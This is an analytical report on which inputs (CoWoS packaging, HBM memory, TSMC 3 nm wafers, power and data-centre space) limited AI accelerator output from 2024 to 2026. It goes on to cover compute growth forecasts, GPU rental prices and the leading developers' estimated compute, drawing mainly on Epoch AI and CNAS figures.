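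A high price cannot make a helium shipment arrive sooner. If a fab has three weeks of helium and its next delivery is six weeks away, it has to halve its use or stop for three weeks, however little the gas costs. Chip makers avoided this in 2026 because their stocks and remaining suppliers met their needs until more helium arrived from the United States.

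## Which input limited AI chip output from 2024 to 2026

Advanced packaging limited the production of AI accelerators until early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the component in shortest supply, and in 2026 TSMC's 3-nanometre logic wafers ran short as well. The evidence for 2024 and 2025 comes mainly from Epoch AI, which estimated what share of the world's supply of each component AI chip designers used. By autumn 2026, some analysts thought the industry was making more accelerators than it had powered buildings to house.

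### How Epoch AI counts components

No company publishes how many wafers or memory stacks go into AI accelerators. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from chip sales for the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon:

1. It estimates how many chips of each type a designer sold in each quarter, mostly from revenue and average prices.
2. It adds chips that the designer had built but not sold. These include 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, a model for the Chinese market that new US export rules blocked in April 2025.
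3. It moves each chip back to the quarter in which factories used the components.
4. It converts chips into wafers and memory, using die sizes, yields and memory per chip.
5. It divides the result by an estimate of world supply.

The fourth step uses these formulas:

logic wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

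HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

The time shift matters because sales grow so fast. Epoch AI assumes that packaging takes place about eight weeks before a sale, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. If designers sell 900,000 chips in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next, the packaging lines handle 1.1 million chips in the first quarter (a third of 900,000 plus two thirds of 1.2 million). Without the shift, the estimate for that quarter would be 900,000, which is 18 percent too low.

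Epoch AI estimates supply differently for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $6.64 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 332,000 wafers, or 369,000 worldwide if TSMC had 90 percent of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures. For memory, it divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. It then checks the totals against Micron's estimates of the whole market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

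Nobody outside these companies knows the exact prices, yields and delays, so Epoch AI gives each a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. It then reports the median and the range of the middle 90 percent of results. This shows how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it would not expose an error that all the inputs share, such as capacity figures that are all too low.

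Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to JPMorgan's estimate of 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JPMorgan 96,000, but JPMorgan's figure covers all the chips that Broadcom helps to make, not only Google's. Analysts in this field share many contacts, so these estimates are not fully independent.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

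Packaging eased during 2025 while memory tightened. The table gives the four designers' combined share of supply.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In 2025, the four companies used about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of CoWoS capacity and 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. Nvidia alone bought 69 percent of the HBM, up from 46 percent in 2024.

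An earlier analysis by Epoch AI gave higher figures for 2025, at more than 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM and about 12 percent of logic. The figures differ mainly because the earlier analysis compared 2025's chips with the packaging capacity available when they were being made, roughly November 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the last months of the severe packaging shortage and leaves out most of the final quarter of 2025, when capacity was largest. Averaging the later analysis's quarterly shares over the same period, weighted by capacity, gives about 89 percent instead of 87.

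The logic figures differ for a similar reason. Epoch AI first estimated supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, but its later quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3.8 million. The larger total alone lowers the share from 12 percent to about 10.5 percent.

### Whether a high share means a shortage

Epoch AI infers from these shares that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. A high share does mean that chip designers could gain little by outbidding other buyers. In the last quarter of 2025, they could have gained at most 3 percent more HBM this way.

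AI chip designers' share of HBM sales can be high without a shortage. Almost nobody else buys HBM, so they would take nearly all of it even if the makers had idle factories. Epoch AI's packaging figures are better evidence because it divides use by capacity, so a share of 99 percent means that the packaging lines were almost full. For HBM, it divides use by sales, which shows who bought the memory but not whether the makers could have produced more. The case for a memory shortage therefore depends on other evidence: all three makers had effectively sold out, prices rose, and customers offered to pay for new production lines.

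The logic figure combines 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, so one process could be short of capacity even if the combined share is low.

The packaging figures give a rough upper limit on the chip output lost to the memory shortage. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the four designers used 84 percent of CoWoS capacity. If the other 16 percent was idle only for lack of memory, enough memory would have let them make 19 percent more chips (100/84) before they ran out of packaging capacity. Quarterly additions of computing capacity were doubling every nine months, so a 19 percent increase equals a little over two months of growth. The actual loss was probably smaller, because designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, used some of the remaining capacity.

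This accounting excludes substrates, glass cloth and optics. A shortage of either substrates or memory would leave packaging lines idle, so we cannot tell from the shares alone which was short. Memory is the better explanation for late 2025 because the general substrate shortage began only in 2026. Similar figures for 2026 would be harder to interpret because the substrate shortage could also explain them.

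### Why high-bandwidth memory ran short

HBM stores data in the same kind of cell as ordinary memory (DRAM), but it holds less data per square millimetre because each chip also needs room for thousands of through-silicon vias and a much wider connection to the processor. The maker stacks about a dozen of these chips, and one faulty chip or joint can ruin the stack.

An example with invented numbers shows how these losses multiply. Suppose HBM needs twice the area per gigabyte, and 75 percent of its chips pass testing, compared with 90 percent of ordinary ones. If each of 12 layers joins correctly 98 percent of the time, 78 percent of stacks work. A working gigabyte of HBM then takes

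2 × (0.90 / 0.75) / 0.78 ≈ 3.1

times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, within CNAS's range of three to four. With 16 layers, the ratio rises to 3.3.

A memory maker can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but its total output falls because HBM takes more wafers per gigabyte. If it takes three times as many, moving 30 of every 100 wafers to HBM cuts the maker's ordinary output by 30 percent and its total output in gigabytes by 20 percent. Phone and computer makers then compete for the remaining ordinary memory. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and that analysts expected the phone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026 and the PC market by 11 percent.

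AI companies have already taken much of the memory chip supply that other buyers can give up. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips made in 2026. At 60 percent, data centres could increase their use by at most two thirds before they needed new factories.

American designers also got a one-time increase in HBM supply when US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. Chinese companies bought about 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024, before the controls took effect. After that, much of the HBM that would have gone to China went to American designers. The share of HBM that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four companies fell from 36 percent to 15 percent in one quarter.

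Memory makers now need more factory space to increase output. They used to fit more data on each wafer with every generation, but CNAS notes that these improvements have stalled over the past decade. Micron does not expect to open its two new plants in Idaho before 2027.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), Nvidia reduced the speed it requires of the HBM4 in its Vera Rubin systems by 13 percent so that more of the memory from existing factories would qualify. The accelerators get their data more slowly, but Nvidia can ship more of them.

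### Memory prices and the makers' forecasts

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the range is 48 to 56 percent for early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent for late 2025. The ranges would overlap only if the estimates for all the components were wrong at once, in the directions that most reduce the increase.

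| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Auxiliary parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Memory accounts for almost two thirds of the increase. A large part of this came from the four designers making more chips and putting more memory on each one.

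Memory prices will matter more in 2027. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper's projection that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 will rise from $600 to $1,300. That would add $5,600 to the cost of an accelerator with eight stacks. Chip designers can accept lower margins or pass the increase on to customers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Higher memory prices may be part of the reason.

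Companies that build data centres are already paying part of the increase. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, and that Meta raised its budget by $10 billion for the same reason. About 13 percent of Microsoft's budget therefore buys no additional equipment. A company that could not raise its budget would have to build less, so higher prices can reduce capacity too.

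The expected end of the shortage keeps getting later. In October 2025, SK Hynix forecast that HBM supply would stay tight through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, the company expected the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Intel's chief executive was slightly more optimistic, expecting no relief until 2028.

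SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, though some of those requests may be duplicates. Its long-term agreements are firmer evidence of demand. Fourteen customers have signed them, covering more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company also says its output is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and that Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance.

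SK Hynix has the money to add capacity faster. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the 40 trillion won it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from a one-off gain on another investment. Yet its share price had fallen by just over half from its mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that data-centre delays would slow AI spending. The company has reason to take that fear seriously because it has been through gluts before.

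### Logic wafers in 2026

AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but outbidding them became harder once the AI chip designers moved to the 3 nm process. Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin both use it, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers combined.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the four used about 180,000 advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025. Two more doublings would bring their annual use to about 1.5 million in 2027. If those were all 3 nm wafers, they would equal 86 percent of annual world 3 nm output at the late-2025 rate.

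CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent from late that year. TSMC delayed maintenance to push some machines beyond their planned output. It reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, and customers have booked its newer 2 nm lines through 2028. One planned factory in Arizona was fully booked before construction began.

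Output still grew quickly. If wafers made up their usual 85 to 90 percent of TSMC's revenue, its revenue from 3 nm wafers was roughly $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Higher prices may explain part of that, but TSMC must also have made many more wafers.

In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, he said the gap was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts, Yicai reported. TSMC has moved the start of its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, and expects to double its annual output of 2 nm wafers that year, but neither will add wafers for accelerators sold in 2026.

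### The case that chips replaced power as the limit

CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip production had become the tightest limit on AI computing, after two years in which companies had most often been short of power. Within chip production, it considered logic wafers and memory to be in shorter supply than packaging. It expected the chip shortage to last at least until the end of 2026.

Its main evidence is statements by executives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named chips as the bottleneck in February. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory in March and said the bottleneck had been power in the past. Wei said in January that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption."

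Of the 16 statements CNAS lists, seven mention only a shortage of computing capacity or supply, which a lack of powered buildings would also cause. Of the nine that point to chips, wafers or memory, four come from companies that sell those products. Lightcap's remark is more useful evidence because OpenAI buys computing capacity and had previously blamed power. CNAS also cites rising rental prices for older accelerators, but these would also rise if new chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity.

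CNAS's view that power was the usual limit in 2024 and 2025 seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that packaging lines were full around the start of 2025. If power had been the limit everywhere, chip designers would have had little reason to fill those lines, and unsold chips would have piled up. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, but it reportedly intended most of them for China and was waiting for export approval.

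Both accounts can be right because companies faced different limits. A company short of power could stop ordering chips while another with empty data centers took its place in the queue. CNAS points out that the limits also affect each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chip makers build fewer factories. If power then arrives sooner than expected, there are too few chips.

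### Data-centre delays in late 2026

By October, several analysts expected a surplus of chips instead of a shortage. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts as saying that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." They forecast that through 2028, US data centres will have about a third less electricity than they need to run the chips the bank expects companies to sell.

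Elon Musk has also changed position. In January he said that xAI would have to "hit the chip wall or make a fab", but by autumn he was warning that there were too few places to put chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has a commercial interest in the second warning because it wants to put processors in orbit.

Delays on the ground are well documented:

- A regulatory research firm counted at least 47 large US projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had refused to approve, in 2026, according to iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Some sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme were among those running late.
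- Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company from the cost of events outside its control, for a data centre in New Mexico after regulators blocked its gas pipeline. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) also reports that Google stopped work on two sites in Finland.
- Half of the large projects that developers had announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, according to the research firm Currence.

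These cases are better evidence about 2027 and 2028 than about 2026, because a site where construction has not begun in October could not have housed chips that year. A cancelled project also does not necessarily leave chips with nowhere to be installed, because developers announce many more projects than they finish. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term, but that would be enough to house every chip if the plans called for twice as many as the factories could make.

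Morgan Stanley's forecast is harder to dismiss because it compares electricity with expected chip sales. If chips and power had to be used in fixed proportions, US buyers could lose a third of those chips without losing any usable computing capacity, and the memory shortage would only cost them money. But an operator short of power can replace old accelerators with new ones that do more work per watt, as the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested. New chips would still add computing capacity this way, though less than they would in a new building. American companies can also put chips in data centres abroad.

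Sales figures for autumn 2026 show no sign yet that construction delays have reduced chip orders. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter. A surplus of chips should eventually lower component prices, but HBM prices are still projected to rise sharply. This evidence, along with the full order books at TSMC and SK Hynix, supports CNAS's view that components were still limiting chip output in late 2026. It does not show that every chip was running, since NVIDIA records a sale whether or not the buyer has electricity.

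If sites do become the limit, this could quickly affect chip makers. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so a delayed building can delay an order by just as long. Nvidia has made its own purchase commitments much further ahead, so if orders were delayed, it would have to find other buyers or hold the stock.

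## Forecasts of chip supply and the growth that followed

AI computing capacity kept growing quickly through all of these shortages. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, close to what Epoch AI's forecast of August 2024 implied. Two other forecasts, about lead times and skilled labour, mostly concern expansions larger than any so far. Capacity might have grown faster with plentiful supplies, even though its growth was close to the forecast.

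### A forecast for training runs in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run, the computation that produces one model, could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. That would continue the existing trend. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and were growing fourfold a year, a rate that would make them about 4,000 times larger in six years.

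Epoch AI considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and the delays when chips exchange data. It gave each input a range of values and calculated the largest training run that each limit would allow. It varied related inputs together, because heavy investment in chips would probably come with heavy investment in power.

For chips, the calculation had three steps:

1. The output of AI chips grows by 30 to 100 percent a year. Epoch AI based this range on packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand CoWoS by 60 percent a year through 2026, SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60 percent a year, and an analyst firm expected HBM output to grow 45 percent.
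2. Each year's new chips are 44 percent faster than the last.
3. One company owns 10 to 40 percent of all the chips in use and devotes most of them to a single run lasting two to nine months.

The median result was a run on 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips next. It expected US data centres to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80 percent of its share for one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts for that run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 6. Epoch AI thought power might still be easier to expand than chip supply, because companies could build new power plants within three to five years.

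The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. It uses the same estimate of 10 to 40 percent for one company's share, so it is not fully independent support. It also assumes that the largest companies will take a bigger share of the supply, which can help them only for a while.

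### Longer waits for larger projects

A later forecast by Epoch AI, with figures up to mid-2025, expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer.

| What the next expansion requires | A developer's investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
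| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Lead times rise by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. The forecast also assumes that investors wait for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. If they committed the money for several expansions at once, the waits would overlap instead of adding up.

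OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI projects that at that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

A simplified calculation gives almost the same dates. Starting from $15 billion in mid-2025, steady growth of 2.2-fold a year reaches $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. If the first 2.2-fold step instead takes a year and each later step takes four months longer than the one before, a delay of about a year for every tenfold increase, growth reaches $1 trillion after 9.3 years, in late 2034. The result depends heavily on the size of the delay. Epoch AI concedes that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which would move the date in this calculation to early 2032.

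Companies can also shorten the waits. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Nvidia makes commitments to suppliers years ahead, which is another reason to doubt that investors will always wait for results.

Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's plans suggest a mild slowdown in capacity growth. It expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

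### Skilled labour as a limit

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a lack of skilled workers makes it unlikely that chip factories could provide more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. They still consider a large expansion from current levels plausible.

This ceiling is far above the current trend. According to Epoch AI, chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million of them were sold that year. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 6 × 10²² a year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold every year until 2034 and every chip runs constantly at its peak rate, the chips will perform a cumulative total of about 6 × 10³³ operations, less than 1 percent of the ceiling. Annual sales would have to grow almost fivefold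 a year for nine years to reach it.

Negele and colleagues' finding therefore counts against scenarios in which chip production itself speeds up enormously, but it doesn't imply that growth will slow from its present rate. They say the finding makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely.

A lack of workers could still slow particular projects well before then. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports a significant talent shortage in the US semiconductor industry, especially in hardware design. Epoch AI's lead-time forecast leaves out the time needed to train workers, so it may understate the wait for a new fab.

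### How fast capacity has grown

Until early 2026, the usual figure for growth was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI obtained it by fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly chip sales, but those sales fall into three quite different periods. This table gives sales in H100-equivalents.

| Period | Companies counted | First quarter | Last quarter | Growth per year |
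|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 to Q4 2022 | Nvidia | 71,000 | 77,000 | 1.2 times |
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | Nvidia, Google | 91,000 | 534,000 | 5.9 times |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 925,000 | 3,892,000 | 2.6 times |

A single trend averages the flat months of 2022, the surge of 2023 and the steadier growth afterwards. Its range reflects uncertainty about that average, not year-to-year variation in growth. The later estimate of 2.5-fold covers only the period since 2024, so the two figures are compatible. The later estimate is better for forecasting because the surge that followed ChatGPT's release inflates the average.

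Epoch AI found some evidence in October 2026 that growth had slowed further, but it was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. It reported its first Rubin revenue the following quarter. Shipments of Google's chips also suggest a recovery. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with computing capacity equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

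Total installed capacity can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. In 2025, new capacity was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, but the total tripled because it was still small compared with the new chips arriving each year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

Epoch AI estimates that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

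### How the 2024 forecast has done

Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions imply that the capacity of new chips would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year (1.3 × 1.44 to 2 × 1.44). Actual growth has been within that range. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales show where the growth came from.

| Nvidia's sales | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | −3% |
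| Logic dies in those accelerators | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | +80% |
| H100-equivalents | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | +185% |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer accelerators but nearly three times as much computing capacity. Most of the 2025 accelerators were Blackwells, which have two logic dies each. The number of dies grew within the range Epoch AI had assumed, but capacity per die grew 58 percent instead of the assumed 44 percent.

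Epoch AI's forecast underestimated packaging capacity, because TSMC later expanded CoWoS faster than it had planned in 2024. The forecast was also too confident about the supply of logic wafers, as TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers ran short within two years. Epoch AI had expected AI chips to need only a small share of TSMC's leading-edge output and did not think wafers would be the main limit, though it mentioned that AI chips could eventually dominate those production lines.

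Chip output now looks less likely to prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. A company that can obtain a fifth of the world's supply would have enough once the world total reaches about 100 million. If the installed total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that level during 2027. A shortage of electricity or of buildings to house the chips could still prevent a run of that size.

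### The largest single data centre

The record for computing capacity at one site has also grown 3.3-fold a year, but this is a separate measurement from the old sales figure. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI had only ten record-setting observations, with uncertain dates and sizes. When it randomly varied the dates and sizes in 1,000 simulations, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

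SpaceX's Colossus 2 then took the lead, with a planned capacity of 1.1 million. Epoch AI expects no site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027, when several projects of 2 million or more should open and return the record to its trend. These projects are more likely to open late than early.

This pause is weak evidence of component shortages. In May 2026 the largest site held less than 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so its owner could have enlarged it by moving chips from elsewhere if the site had enough power and space. The pause fits Epoch AI's lead-time argument better, since setting the next record requires a very large building that takes years to complete.

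### Growth without a comparison

Sales equal the smaller of what buyers want and what suppliers can deliver, so during a shortage they reflect only supply. Measuring the sales lost to a shortage would require knowing how much companies would have bought if every component had been plentiful.

If sales would have grown threefold a year with ample supply instead of 2.5-fold, they would have reached 9 times their starting level after two years instead of 6.25 times. The shortage would then have reduced sales in the second year by 31 percent. If sales would have grown only 2.5-fold a year anyway, the shortage would have had no effect on sales, but the sales record would be the same.

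Chip sales grew fastest during a severe shortage, rising about sixfold in 2023, when packaging first limited chip production. Demand was growing so quickly from such a small base that supply could multiply and still fall far behind. Sales could hardly have kept rising sixfold a year, so the later slowdown doesn't prove that shortages were reducing growth.

Earlier growth is a poor substitute for the missing comparison, because demand before ChatGPT's release doesn't show what buyers wanted afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth since 2024 has been slightly faster.

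Without the memory shortage, chip designers could have made at most 19 percent more chips in late 2025 before they ran out of packaging capacity. If a loss of that size lasted all year, additions could have grown 3.2-fold instead of 2.7-fold. With unlimited packaging as well, additions could have grown faster, until they reached some other limit.

Money might have been that limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined cash flow from operations in the third quarter. Cheaper components would have let the companies buy more with each dollar, but they would still have had to borrow or raise money to keep increasing their budgets at the same rate.

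An economic model that simulates ample supply has to assume how hard supply is to expand. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses two years as the normal time for expanding computing capital substantially. Faster expansion costs extra, and that extra cost rises with the fourth power of the speed, compared with the square for ordinary capital. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the extra cost by 16 instead of 4. This captures the general difficulty of expanding quickly well, but the exponent is a reasonable guess between 3 and 5, and a different choice would change the extra cost.

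Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argues that TSMC's reluctance to expand is already hurting the AI industry. It quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy: "As fast as we're adding capacity right now, we're monetizing it." This is good evidence that Amazon could have sold more computing, but it doesn't show whether chips, electricity or buildings kept Amazon from adding more, or how much more it would have added.

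### What rental prices show

Companies rent out accelerators by the hour, and prices rise within days when demand exceeds supply. Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, but CNAS reported that by spring 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier.

H100 rents fell during the clearest component shortage on record, so rents may be a poor measure of such shortages. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that one index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. TSMC's packaging lines were almost full for much of that period, but more than 300 companies had begun renting out H100s, and Blackwell was starting to replace them.

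H100 rental prices rose again the following winter. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent increase for one-year contracts. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* gave a lower figure, based on sources in China. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to a jump in demand, citing in part the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. Computing supply was still growing over those months, so demand must have grown faster.

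Prices for newer chips rose even more sharply. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that the rent for a B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, around the time that AI companies released new models. Ample materials could not have prevented this increase. Only idle chips could have met the demand, because production of an accelerator begins about sixteen weeks before it ships, and even a factory with every input in stock could not have responded within six weeks.

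Tunguz notes that a few months earlier, in November 2025, so many B200s became available that they cost only $0.28 an hour more than the older H200. By late April the gap was $1.80. Such swings reflect the timing of deliveries and model releases more than the lasting effect of a material shortage.

High GPU rents have lasted longer than a single spike, which makes a purely temporary explanation less likely. Spheron, which also rents out GPUs, found that its competitor Nebius had raised its H100 list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. Large customers usually pay less than the list price, but a 17 percent increase on a chip from 2022 would be hard to sustain if computing were plentiful.

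Even a reliable price index would not show how much capacity was missing, because that depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose a shortage alone raised rents by 40 percent. If buyers rent about half a percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, they would have rented 18 percent more at the old price. If they rent 1 percent more, they would have rented 40 percent more. Nobody has a good estimate of this response for AI computing. A shortage of powered buildings would also raise rents in the same way as a shortage of chips.

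### Order backlogs and revised plans

Backlogs grow when customers order more than a supplier can make, and also when they order further ahead. A supplier that sells $100 million of parts a quarter has a backlog of $100 million if customers order one quarter in advance. If they switch to two-year contracts, the backlog rises to $800 million even if they use no more parts. Many customers began ordering further ahead in 2026. Lumentum's agreement with the wafer maker AXT, for example, runs until 2031, so AXT's record backlog does not measure the current shortage.

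Suppliers' statements about unmet demand also vary too much to be taken at face value. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. Seven months later, investors estimated that TSMC's packaging capacity was only about 20 percent short of demand. The two figures cover different production steps, but every leading accelerator needs both. Some customers were probably asking for more wafers than they expected to get, so orders backed by deposits are better evidence of demand.

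Revised production plans are more specific. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million because of limited packaging, and this can now be compared with shipments. Broadcom shipped 800,000 chips in the third quarter, about 65 percent more than in the second, which implies about 485,000 in the second. If it shipped no more than that in the first quarter, it would have to ship more than 2.2 million in the fourth to reach 4 million. Even reaching 3 million would take about 1.2 million, about 50 percent more than in the third. The lower forecast therefore looks justified, unless Google received many chips through other companies, but it covers only Google and not the industry's total output.

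Buyers' actions are harder to dismiss than their statements. CNAS reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours and that Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not buy new servers quickly enough. Both decisions had drawbacks, since Anthropic risked losing customers and Meta kept less efficient machines. But Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in four months, and a company can run short of computing capacity after such a jump even when its suppliers are expanding as planned. Meta's decision is stronger evidence of a component shortage, because CNAS links it directly to tight memory supplies.

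## How far a hardware shortage slows AI progress

A shortage of memory or packaging reduces the world's total computing capacity, but an AI developer with enough money can maintain its own capacity by buying a larger share of the total. Less hardware also doesn't always lead to worse models, because better training methods get more out of the same chips.

### How much computing the leading developers use

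Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The table's last column compares each estimate with 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity in operation worldwide if new chips take three months to install.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of operating capacity |
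|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% |

The five would have had about half of operating capacity if installation took six months, but less than a third if every chip sold was already running.

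These figures are modelled estimates. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to estimate how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, such as serving cloud customers and recommending videos.

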